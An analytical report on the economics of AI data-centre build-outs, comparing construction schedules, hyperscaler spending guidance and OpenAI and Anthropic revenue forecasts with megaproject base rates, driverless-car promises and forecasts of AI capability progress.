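Both programmes tried to avoid the stricter air-quality review, xAI by treating its turbines as temporary and the New Mexico developers by splitting their plant in two. xAI's turbines were already running when the regulators decided. The New Mexico developers also built ahead of their permits, but they started with the buildings, which are useless without the power plant. Abilene's developers applied for an air permit for the first buildings, and the project still came close to the base-rate schedule for its cost, so a builder does not have to run turbines without permits to finish in a normal time. Running them without permits saved xAI months, at the risk that a court or regulator would order them off. A lender would have to price that risk, and a cautious tenant might refuse it.

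If the case for modular projects is right, small steps should help, but Abilene was built in smaller steps than Colossus 2 and progressed more slowly. Both campuses still gained from opening in phases. New Mexico's fuel cells also come in small identical units, but the site could not open in phases because every unit depends on one pipeline designed for that location.

We cannot tell from two programmes how much each of these factors matters. Colossus differs from Stargate in its buildings, ownership, approach to permits and size of steps, so any of these could explain its speed. Colossus is also famous because it was fast, so, like Apollo, it cannot be used to estimate a base rate.

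Stargate's remaining sites offer a better comparison. Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them at the sites in Wisconsin, Michigan, Shackelford County and New Mexico. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that all four would be complete in the last quarter of 2028. The Wisconsin and Michigan sites will draw power from the grid, while the other two will generate it from gas on site. If the grid-powered sites open on time and the gas-powered ones are late, the source of power will explain the delays better than the number of partners.

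## AI revenue and capital spending against forecasts

A data centre that opens on time can still lose money if it costs too much, customers pay too little for its computing, or its chips go out of date too soon. The megaproject studies compared each project's cost and use with the forecasts used to justify it. A similar comparison is possible for AI because listed companies announce their capital spending in advance and the press has reported some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's forecasts.

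### Spending plans and actual spending

Early each year the hyperscalers tell investors how much they expect to spend, and they revise this guidance every quarter. The table is in billions of dollars. Its actual figures for 2025 come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, and its 2026 guidance comes from Fitzgerald. Microsoft's accounting year ends in June, so its 2025 figures are hard to compare with the others.

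| | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first guidance | About 100 | About 75 | 60–65 | – |
| 2025, guidance in October | About 125 | 91–93 | 70–72 | – |
| 2025, actual | 132 | 91 | 72 | – |
| 2026, guidance in January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | Over 140 (estimate) |
| 2026, guidance in July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 |
| 2026, guidance in October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 |

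Amazon, Google and Meta together made $295 billion in capital expenditures in 2025, about 24% more than they had first announced. By October 2026, their combined guidance for 2026 was 11% higher than in January, using the midpoint of each range.

The 2026 forecasts could turn out too high. Google would have to spend $63–73 billion in the last quarter to reach its forecast range, after spending $51 billion in the third. Meta would have to spend $49–59 billion, after $35 billion. Microsoft has cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Delays like this lower a hyperscaler's spending for the year, whereas delays usually raise the total cost of a railway.

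### Why higher spending is not a cost overrun

Flyvbjerg's overruns compare two prices for the same thing, such as a railway between two towns. Guidance covers whatever a company decides to buy that year, and none of these companies fixed the number of gigawatts in advance. Two things determine the total:

spending = capacity bought × cost per unit of capacity

Suppose a company plans to buy 4 GW of data center capacity at $41 billion per GW, for $164 billion, and ends up spending $200 billion. It may have bought 4.9 GW at the expected price, or 4 GW at $50 billion per GW, a 22% overrun. Its accounts would show the same total in both cases.

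To tell the two apart, an outsider needs to know how much capacity the money bought. Companies often pay for chips months before the data halls open, so a year's spending is best compared with the capacity that opens somewhat later. Newer chips may also cost more per gigawatt but do more computing with the same power, in which case cost per unit of computing is a better measure than cost per gigawatt. The best evidence would be the price of the same chip, or the cost of the same type of hall, in successive years.

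Anthropic's accounts come closer to showing a rise in cost. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. Anthropic blamed the fall in its profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. If the ratio had stayed at 2.08, its third-quarter computing would have cost about $8.2 billion. It actually cost $9.9 billion, or 21% more, but some of the difference may be extra computing for research and training, which brings in no revenue at first.

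Anthropic also spent 23% more than projected on running its models for customers in 2025, because it prioritized keeping the service available over limiting cost, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic hits $9B revenue run rate in 2025* (2026). This is the closest of these figures to a cost overrun, and it is about the size of the average overrun for roads.

### Revenue forecasts

AI companies often report an annualized run rate, which is revenue from a recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year. When a company is growing fast, its run rate is far above its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's run rate reached $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was $4.6 billion.

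OpenAI's forecasts are the easiest to check. *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year* (Isaac and Griffith, 2024) reports the forecast the company was giving investors in September 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets ambitious revenue target of $25 billion in two years* gives the forecast for 2026, and Quartz gives a revised forecast for 2025. The 2025 result comes from a leaked audited statement that capefearadvisors quotes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

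| OpenAI's revenue | Forecast | Made in | Outcome | Outcome against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | September 2024 | $3.7 billion | Equal |
| 2025 | $11.6 billion | September 2024 | $13.1 billion | 13% higher |
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | Early 2025 | $13.1 billion | 3% higher |
| 2026 | $25.6 billion | 2024 | $32–35 billion (estimate) | 27–36% higher |
| Run rate at the end of 2026 | $70 billion | October 2026 | $50 billion at the end of November | 29% lower so far |

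The estimate for 2026 starts from OpenAI's reported quarterly revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives $6.7 billion for the second quarter, up 18% on the first, and $10 billion for the third. The first nine months therefore total about $22.4 billion. The last quarter would add $10 billion if revenue stayed the same, or $12.5 billion at an annual run rate of $50 billion.

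OpenAI's yearly forecasts from 2024 were too low, but its latest short-term forecast looks too high. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, reports the expectation of $70 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, puts the end-of-November run rate about 20% below internal expectations and roughly level with two months earlier. The current run rate had also been in doubt, and in October Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected earlier reports of it.

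Anthropic has grown faster than OpenAI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2026) in December 2025 that Anthropic's revenue would quite likely pass OpenAI's within a year. It did so in the second quarter of 2026, with $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion. These figures overstate Anthropic's lead because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Comparing each company with its own forecasts avoids this problem.

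Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, is a better source than leaks because the company is legally liable for what it contains. According to Sacra, the amended version gives these figures:

| Anthropic | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $0.63 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | About $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $2.08 |
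| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $1.72 |

(The figures for 2025 and the first quarter in the last column follow from the revenue and computing costs that Anthropic disclosed.)

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue forecasts over a year or more tended to be too low, whereas first-year use of infrastructure averaged 0.83 of the forecast. However, OpenAI and Anthropic are a poor reference class. They are two of the most successful companies in the industry, and people follow their forecasts because they succeeded. A fair sample would include the AI companies that raised money in 2024 and have since closed or been sold cheaply.

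Higher revenue did not bring OpenAI higher profits. It expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, and in 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.9 billion. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, according to The Information, as quoted by Forlini. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was only $567 million, and excluding payments in shares and some donations, it made a profit of 15% of revenue.

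### One gigawatt, with one input changed at a time

Whether the spending is profitable depends on how cost, income and time combine. The calculation below shows this for the owner of a single 1 GW campus, who rents out its computing capacity.

- **Cost.** The campus costs $41 billion, as in Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown: $13 billion for buildings and power and $28 billion for computing equipment.
- **Income.** Customers pay $13 billion a year. This is roughly the rate in Oracle's 2025 contract with OpenAI, worth $300 billion for 4.5 GW over about five years.
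- **Running cost.** Electricity, repairs, staff and insurance cost $2 billion a year. This is an assumption, close to what remains of Epoch AI's $8.5 billion yearly cost after writing off the campus.
- **Useful life.** The chips earn money for five years and are then worthless. The buildings and power supply lose their value evenly over 20 years, so $9.75 billion of it is left after five.
- **Discount rate.** The owner discounts future income at 10% a year.

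Each year's income, less running cost, is $11 billion. At 10%, five such payments are worth 3.79 times one payment today, and a dollar in five years is worth 62 cents. The value of the project today is therefore:

11 × 3.79 + 9.75 × 0.62 − 41 = $6.8 billion

The owner recovers the investment, earns 10% a year on it, and has $6.8 billion left over. The total return is nearly 16% a year.

| Change | Value today |
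|---|---|
| None | +$6.8 billion |
| Six months late, and the chips also arrive six months late | +$5.8 billion |
| Six months late, with the chips already on site | +$1.8 billion |
| 43% dearer | −$10.9 billion |
| 17% less used | −$1.6 billion |
| Chips last three years | −$5.3 billion |
| Chips last six years | +$12.0 billion |

A negative value means that the owner earns less than 10% a year, and not necessarily that the campus loses money outright.

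The 43% and 17% are the average errors for public investments. The 43% overrun is probably too high for this campus, because the earlier calculation, which treated the computing equipment like a solar farm, gave 18%. An 18% overrun would leave the owner about $0.6 billion short. The campus breaks even if it costs 16% more, if income falls by 14%, or if the chips last just under four years.

A chip that sits unused on site for six months loses a tenth of its working life, and the owner never recovers that half-year's income. If delivery is put off until the site has power, the owner mainly loses half a year's return on the buildings. Companies therefore have a reason to time chip deliveries to the electricity supply rather than to the announced opening date.

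The income is the least certain input. A rent of $13 billion makes sense for OpenAI only if its customers pay it much more than that for what the computing produces. The 17% case also assumes that the owner loses income when use falls, but under many contracts the tenant has to pay anyway, and the owner loses income only if the tenant runs out of money.

### How long the chips earn money

Accountants' and critics' estimates of how long a chip lasts differ by a factor of two or three. Google writes off servers and networking equipment over six years, and these made up about 65% of its $51 billion of spending in the third quarter. Writing off that quarter's purchases adds about $5.6 billion a year to its costs. If the equipment lasted three years, they would add $11.1 billion.

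Storm (2025) argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that AI chips could become economically obsolete within two or three years. A chip that still works can be obsolete in this sense if newer chips do the same computing so cheaply that renting out the old one no longer covers its electricity and upkeep.

The rental of Colossus 1 is evidence against AI chips having a useful life as short as two years. The data centre opened in the summer of 2024. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to use it until May 2029, when its oldest chips will be nearly five years old. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so it does not prove that the chips will earn that much for five years. The price also reflects a shortage of computing. If computing became plentiful, as fibre did after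 2001, customers would abandon old chips first.

### How much revenue the build-out needs

Published estimates of the revenue required measure different things. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue must grow 64% a year for two years, counting only the data centres that companies have already committed to build.

PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. This assumes that 40–50% of revenue remains after the direct cost of providing the service, which gives a gross profit of about $175 billion at either end of the range. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. At the same ratio of revenue to valuation, it would need revenue of roughly $540–700 billion in 2030.

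Anthropic's contracts commit it to paying suppliers $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. To keep the third quarter's ratio of revenue to computing cost, it would need about $120 billion of revenue in that period, 77% more than its annualized third-quarter revenue.

The gap is larger for OpenAI. CFi.CN's *OpenAI营收不及预期 AI全产业链遭重挫* (2026) puts the company's computing commitments up to 2030 at $750 billion, or about $190 billion a year if spread evenly over four years. That is nearly four times its current run rate.

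The gigawatt campus breaks even with an income of $11.2 billion a year, or 27 cents for each dollar invested. At that ratio, the four hyperscalers' capital spending guidance for 2026, about $730 billion, would need an income of about $200 billion a year for five years to break even. That estimate is too high for AI alone, since some of the money goes into warehouses and ordinary cloud services. Storm's figure of $5 trillion for data centres between 2026 and 2030 would need about $1.4 trillion a year once they were all open.

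| Estimate | What the revenue has to cover | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and Gildea | Yearly cost of committed data centres | Growth of 64% a year for two years |
| Anthropic's contracts | Payments due by September 2027 | $120 billion in that year |
| PitchBook | A $965 billion valuation of Anthropic | $345–450 billion in 2030 |
| Gigawatt calculation | The four hyperscalers' spending in 2026 | $200 billion a year |
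| Gigawatt calculation | Storm's $5 trillion | $1.4 trillion a year |

The last two rows show what data centre owners need to earn. AI companies that rent the computing have to charge their own customers more than that, since they also pay researchers and sales staff. At Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of rent to sales, $200 billion of rent would require about $340 billion of sales.

Growth of 64% a year is about 13% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, but OpenAI's run rate did not grow between September and November. Amazon has promised that AWS can grow more than 40% in each of 2027 and 2028, and investors can check this before its trillion-dollar promise falls due.

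### Storm's case that the spending cannot pay

Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, published his argument in December 2025. He thinks the investment will fail for four reasons.

1. Customers will not pay enough for the modest services that language models offer. Chinese competition will push prices down while the cost of running the models rises faster than revenue.
2. AI companies will have to borrow heavily against chips that may be obsolete before they have repaid the debt.
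3. Shortages of workers, materials and grid connections will stretch the time needed to build a large data centre from about two years to seven or more.
4. Larger models bring diminishing returns and will stay too unreliable for important work.

The first reason fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so its costs did not outgrow its revenue. Prices fell, as Storm predicted, and Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But customers bought so much more that revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion over the same period, although it fell from 150% to 109% of revenue.

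The fourth reason has held up worst. Models improved a great deal in 2026, and businesses have trusted them with more paid work. The number of Anthropic customers spending over $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 in September 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

Storm is partly right about building times. Transformers and gas pipelines have delayed some sites, but Abilene took 29 months and Colossus 2 about half that, both far less than seven years. His point about debt is the strongest, because a slowdown in revenue would be enough to prove it right, even if the technology works.

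### The case that spending shows large gains to come

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, start from the same spending and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They count $155 billion of capital spending by five companies in 2022 and expect $1,090 billion in 2027. They reason that profit-seeking companies would invest this much only if they expected to earn it back, so the amount shows how much more productive the companies expect AI to become.

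Their model describes the output of the AI sector as:

output = z^(1−α) × K^α

Here K is the sector's capital, z its productivity, and α the share of income that goes to capital. A company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar earns just enough to cover wear and the return investors require. In this model, the best amount of capital is proportional to z. If companies want 2.7 times as much capital and nothing else has changed, they must think productivity is 2.7 times as high. The economists do not need to know the required return because it cancels out.

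A rough calculation shows why a sevenfold rise in spending can imply only a 2.7-fold rise in productivity. Suppose equipment loses 28% of its value each year, a rate chosen here for illustration. Spending of $155 billion a year then just maintains a stock of about $550 billion. About $400 billion of that stock survives the year, so companies would have to spend about $1,100 billion, roughly seven times as much, to raise the stock to 2.7 times its size in one year. If the equipment instead lasted six years, the same rise in spending would imply that productivity only doubles. The useful life of chips therefore matters to the optimistic argument as well.

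Wachter and Wachter set the size of one boom at 2.7 and assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years. Depending on how many booms occur, AI adds 5 to 58 percentage points to GDP by 2030 and makes up 8% to 39% of the economy. They contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, based on the tasks AI could take over, that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% in ten years.

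The argument is weak where it infers what will happen from what companies expect. The same reasoning would have predicted enormous gains from Britain's railway spending in 1847, but the lines of that boom earned only about 2.5% a year.

A sevenfold rise in spending could also reflect the investment race described earlier as much as expected productivity gains. The Wachters' model omits this race and assumes that companies can always find the money.

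Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are spending nearly all their cash flow on AI, which rules out one explanation, that they privately expect little from it and are only trying to impress investors. Their combined free cash flow in the year to September 2026 was $62 billion, 70% less than a year earlier.

### Dearer money and contracts that tenants can leave

Borrowing became harder for some AI companies in the autumn of 2026. By early December the ten-year US Treasury yield was above 5%, and CFi.CN reported that the Federal Reserve would probably raise interest rates the following week. OpenAI cut the amount it wanted to raise from $30 billion to $20 billion and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, but still had trouble finding investors. Shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 12% when news came out on 4 December that OpenAI's revenue was flat.

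Investors were still willing to fund companies they trusted. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion, the most ever, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). By early December, the shares were trading 45% above the offer price.

Higher rates alone lower the value of the gigawatt campus from $6.8 billion to $4.2 billion at a discount rate of 12%, and to $0.7 billion at 15%. The time allowed for repayment matters more. If lenders provide 80% of the cost, $32.8 billion, at 8% interest, repaying it over five years takes $8.2 billion a year, which the campus can cover from the $11 billion it earns a year. If lenders came to share Storm's view and wanted their money back in three years, the payments would be $12.7 billion a year, more than the campus earns.

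Lenders also look at whether the tenant can leave. Tully counts $630 billion of commitments in the October prospectus, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Its contract with Google sets a minimum spend. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote (quoted in Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). A week later it disclosed a total of $895 billion, which seems to cover more kinds of commitment.

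At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed up for $13.8 billion of services that it had not yet provided, about a sixty-fifth of what it had promised its suppliers. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract and can stop buying. The strict data centre contracts therefore protect owners from a small fall in demand, but not from one large enough to bankrupt the tenant.

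Other contracts put the risk of delay on the owner. In 2025 Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft from its New Jersey campus, which fell behind schedule. The company disclosed that Microsoft can cancel any service that Nebius fails to deliver by the agreed date and cannot provide from another site. Under the Colossus 1 deal, Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice even if nothing is late.

Such a clause makes a short delay much more expensive. If the gigawatt campus opens six months late with its chips already on site, its value falls to $1.8 billion. If the tenant then leaves and the next one pays 17% less rent, the value falls to minus $5.6 billion. Lenders who expect this would ask for a higher rate or a smaller loan before construction starts, so the base rate for delay affects borrowing costs as well as the opening date.

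## Promised capabilities: driverless cars and language models

AI companies will earn the revenue they need only if their models keep improving, so their lenders and shareholders also rely on forecasts of what models will be able to do. Forecasts of this kind have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In the 2010s, carmakers and technology companies promised driverless cars by about 2020, and most of them later gave up. In the early 2020s, forecasters mostly underestimated how well language models would score on tests.

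### What companies promised for about 2020

Engineers had some reason to be confident about driverless cars. By the middle of 2015 Google's test cars had driven a million miles by themselves, with an employee ready to take over. Chris Urmson, who led the project, said that year that his team meant to make sure his eleven-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence when he became old enough for one in four and a half years. Other companies soon announced their own target dates.

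| Company | Promise | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | A fully autonomous car in series production by 2021 | 2016 | Its 2021 model had driver assistance only |
| Ford | A car without steering wheel or pedals, in high volume, for ride services in 2021 | 2016 | Closed its developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft | Most of its rides in autonomous cars within five years | 2016 | Sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
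| Tesla | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | 2016 | Missed the date |
| General Motors | A driverless taxi service in dense cities in 2019 | 2017 | Small service from 2022; ended funding in 2024 |
| Waymo | Up to 20,000 cars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | 2018 | About 57,000 trips a day in early 2026 |
| Tesla | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | 2019 | First paid rides in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

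No company in the table met the date it had promised. The table is not a random sample, since people remember the promises that failed. Some people in the industry were also cautious at the time. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that the industry was "not even close" to a car that could drive itself anywhere.

In October 2022 Bloomberg, citing the consultancy McKinsey, put the driverless car industry's spending at about $100 billion. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo AI that month. Uber had already handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, and invested $400 million in the company as part of the deal. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits,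 and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Apple abandoned its car project in 2024.

Waymo, as Google's project is now called, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020. This technically met the date that most of the industry had named, but the service covered only a few suburbs of Phoenix. Waymo took almost four more years to open its San Francisco service to everyone. In February 2026, when it raised $16 billion, it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is about 57,000 a day, or 6% of the million daily trips it had described in 2018. The 94% shortfall is close to the Space Shuttle's 91% shortfall in flights. In China, Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Tesla began running some of its Austin cars without an employee on board in January 2026.

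### Why a good demonstration was a poor guide

A driverless car has to be far more reliable than a demonstration can show. American drivers are involved in about one death per 80 million miles, so a million test miles provide almost no evidence about whether a car is as safe as a human driver.

Suppose a car needs human help once every 1,000 miles, and its maker wants to run it without a driver once it needs help only every million miles. Its failure rate has to fall a thousandfold, which takes about ten halvings, even though the car already completes 99% of ten-mile trips unaided and would seem nearly finished to a passenger. The work takes five years if engineers can halve the rate every six months, or ten if each halving takes a year.

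A forecaster who measures progress by the share of trips completed will think the job is 99% done, when more than half the years of work may remain. Forecasters can make the same mistake about AI models whenever a customer needs the model to work unsupervised. A promise to assist people is much easier to keep than a promise to replace them, and carmakers sold a great deal of driver assistance after 2016.

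### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of language models' test scores have the opposite record. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well the models would do a year later. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, about half experts and half superforecasters (forecasters with outstanding records), predicted AI's progress, among many other things.

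| Forecast | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems, in mid-2022 | Professional forecasters, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, in mid-2022 | Professional forecasters, 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
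| The same | Experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for gold. Both groups had expected this much later, with a median date of 2035 for the superforecasters and 2030 for the experts.

Progress was faster still on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026, fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. On average, a large data centre takes longer than that to build.

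Forecasters also have trouble measuring progress with tests that models have almost solved, because those tests can no longer show how far the models have advanced. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how models nearly solved new tests as fast as researchers wrote them. Writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues similarly find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

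Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, described month by month how AI might overtake human researchers in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, though most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. With newer data, the figure was about 75% by July 2026. Progress in 2025 therefore fell short of this very rapid forecast by about a third or less, whereas the tournament's superforecasters had predicted Olympiad gold ten years too late.

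### Usefulness at work

Forecasts of how much models would help people at work have more often been too high. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning researchers 38%. Afterwards the programmers still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

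The tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is weak evidence about 2026. The programmers' misjudgement of their own speed still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of self-reports by staff at AI companies.

METR also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. The length of a task is the time it takes a skilled person. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and many forecasts extrapolate this growth.

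Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with data on the tasks that OpenAI and Google staff actually give their agents. By his reconstruction, the trend implied that on 1 September 2026 the best model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. This was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes).

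Part of that gap comes from comparing the best model anywhere with the models these two companies were using. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41, still a very large difference. Real assignments often lack the clear goal and checkable answer that benchmark tasks have.

One objection Naam answers is that some real assignments are impossible. If the idea behind a quarter of all research tasks were wrong, neither an agent nor a person could reach 80% success on them at any length, and the 80% horizon would look tiny however good the agent was. This problem affects the 50% horizon less, and OpenAI's agents do much better on that measure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that in November they completed 46% of delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon is therefore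 probably a little under two to four hours, against 12 minutes at 80%. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful mainly to someone who can check its work.

### The research intern and other dated promises

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that it was "plausible" the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

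On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Constantin (2026) reports in *'We now have an AI research intern'* that Altman repeated the claim on stage at the end of the month.

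By this definition the promise came true on time, which no promise in the driverless table did. But OpenAI judged the result itself, using its own measurements and a definition it set out in the announcement. The 46% success rate two months later fits the definition, since an agent that fails about half its afternoon-long tasks can still finish some that take days. Whether the agent deserves to be called an intern depends on how often a human intern would have finished the same tasks. OpenAI notes that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The second goal, a full AI researcher, will be harder to meet by choosing a convenient definition, because it implies working without much of that supervision.

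Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In October 2025 he said the 90% figure was true at Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. AI therefore reached that level about a month late at his own company and a good deal later for programmers in general. As with Waymo in Phoenix, the capability arrived close to the predicted date in the most favourable setting and spread more slowly elsewhere.

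Dates for general intelligence are harder to score. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025, and it was not. Researchers' forecasts, by contrast, have moved earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined forecast gave even odds by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the survey a year later.

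The 2,778 researchers in the later survey also gave AI at least a 50% chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Coding agents could do this by 2026.

Until general intelligence arrives, a record of predicted dates for it will always look too optimistic. A forecast of 2025 has already failed, but a forecast of 2047 cannot fail until that year or until general intelligence arrives sooner. The record of driverless-car forecasts has a similar bias. The Olympiad forecasts do not, because the event has happened and we can see which forecasters expected it too late.

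### How late data centres affect capability

Whether construction delays slow the models down depends on how much of their progress comes from more computing. Researchers usually combine the two sources of progress in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computation the newest methods need to reach the same ability. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that it grows about sixfold a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, close to the historical rate for the largest models, then effective compute, the product of the two, grows 24-fold a year.

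Because the two factors multiply, one adds their logarithms to find each one's share of the progress. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39 and that of 6 is 1.79, for a total of 3.18. If no new computing capacity opened for a year but algorithms improved as usual, progress would be:

1.79 / 3.18 = 56% of normal

A late data centre usually delays growth in computing capacity rather than ending it. Compute accounts for 44% of progress, so if all new capacity arrives six months late, models fall about 2.6 months behind where they would have been.

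Evidence from Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, suggests that algorithms may matter even more than this. Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, though a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest may have taken more.

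One of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run uses 40% of that speed, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The first Colossus site had that many chips by September 2024. So the final training run for most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fitted into a month at a data centre that was already two years old, and a delay in building a gigawatt campus would not have prevented it.

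Models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, which benefits most obviously from scale. They then improve at particular kinds of task through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's index of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149.

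### The objection that algorithms need computing too

The 56% assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same speed without new data centres. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research output depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

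Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so research output has to keep growing to sustain steady progress. If computing supplies half of that growth and then stops growing, algorithmic progress eventually falls to half its usual rate, and total progress to 28% of normal. The fall would be gradual, since researchers would keep the chips they already had. Companies could also move chips from serving customers to running experiments, but they would lose revenue.

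In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assume that spending on computing also produces algorithmic progress. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025, so in their model the growth of time horizons must be proportional to the growth of compute. They then apply this result to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows more slowly in later years. In some cases the projected delay is very large, with models reaching a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

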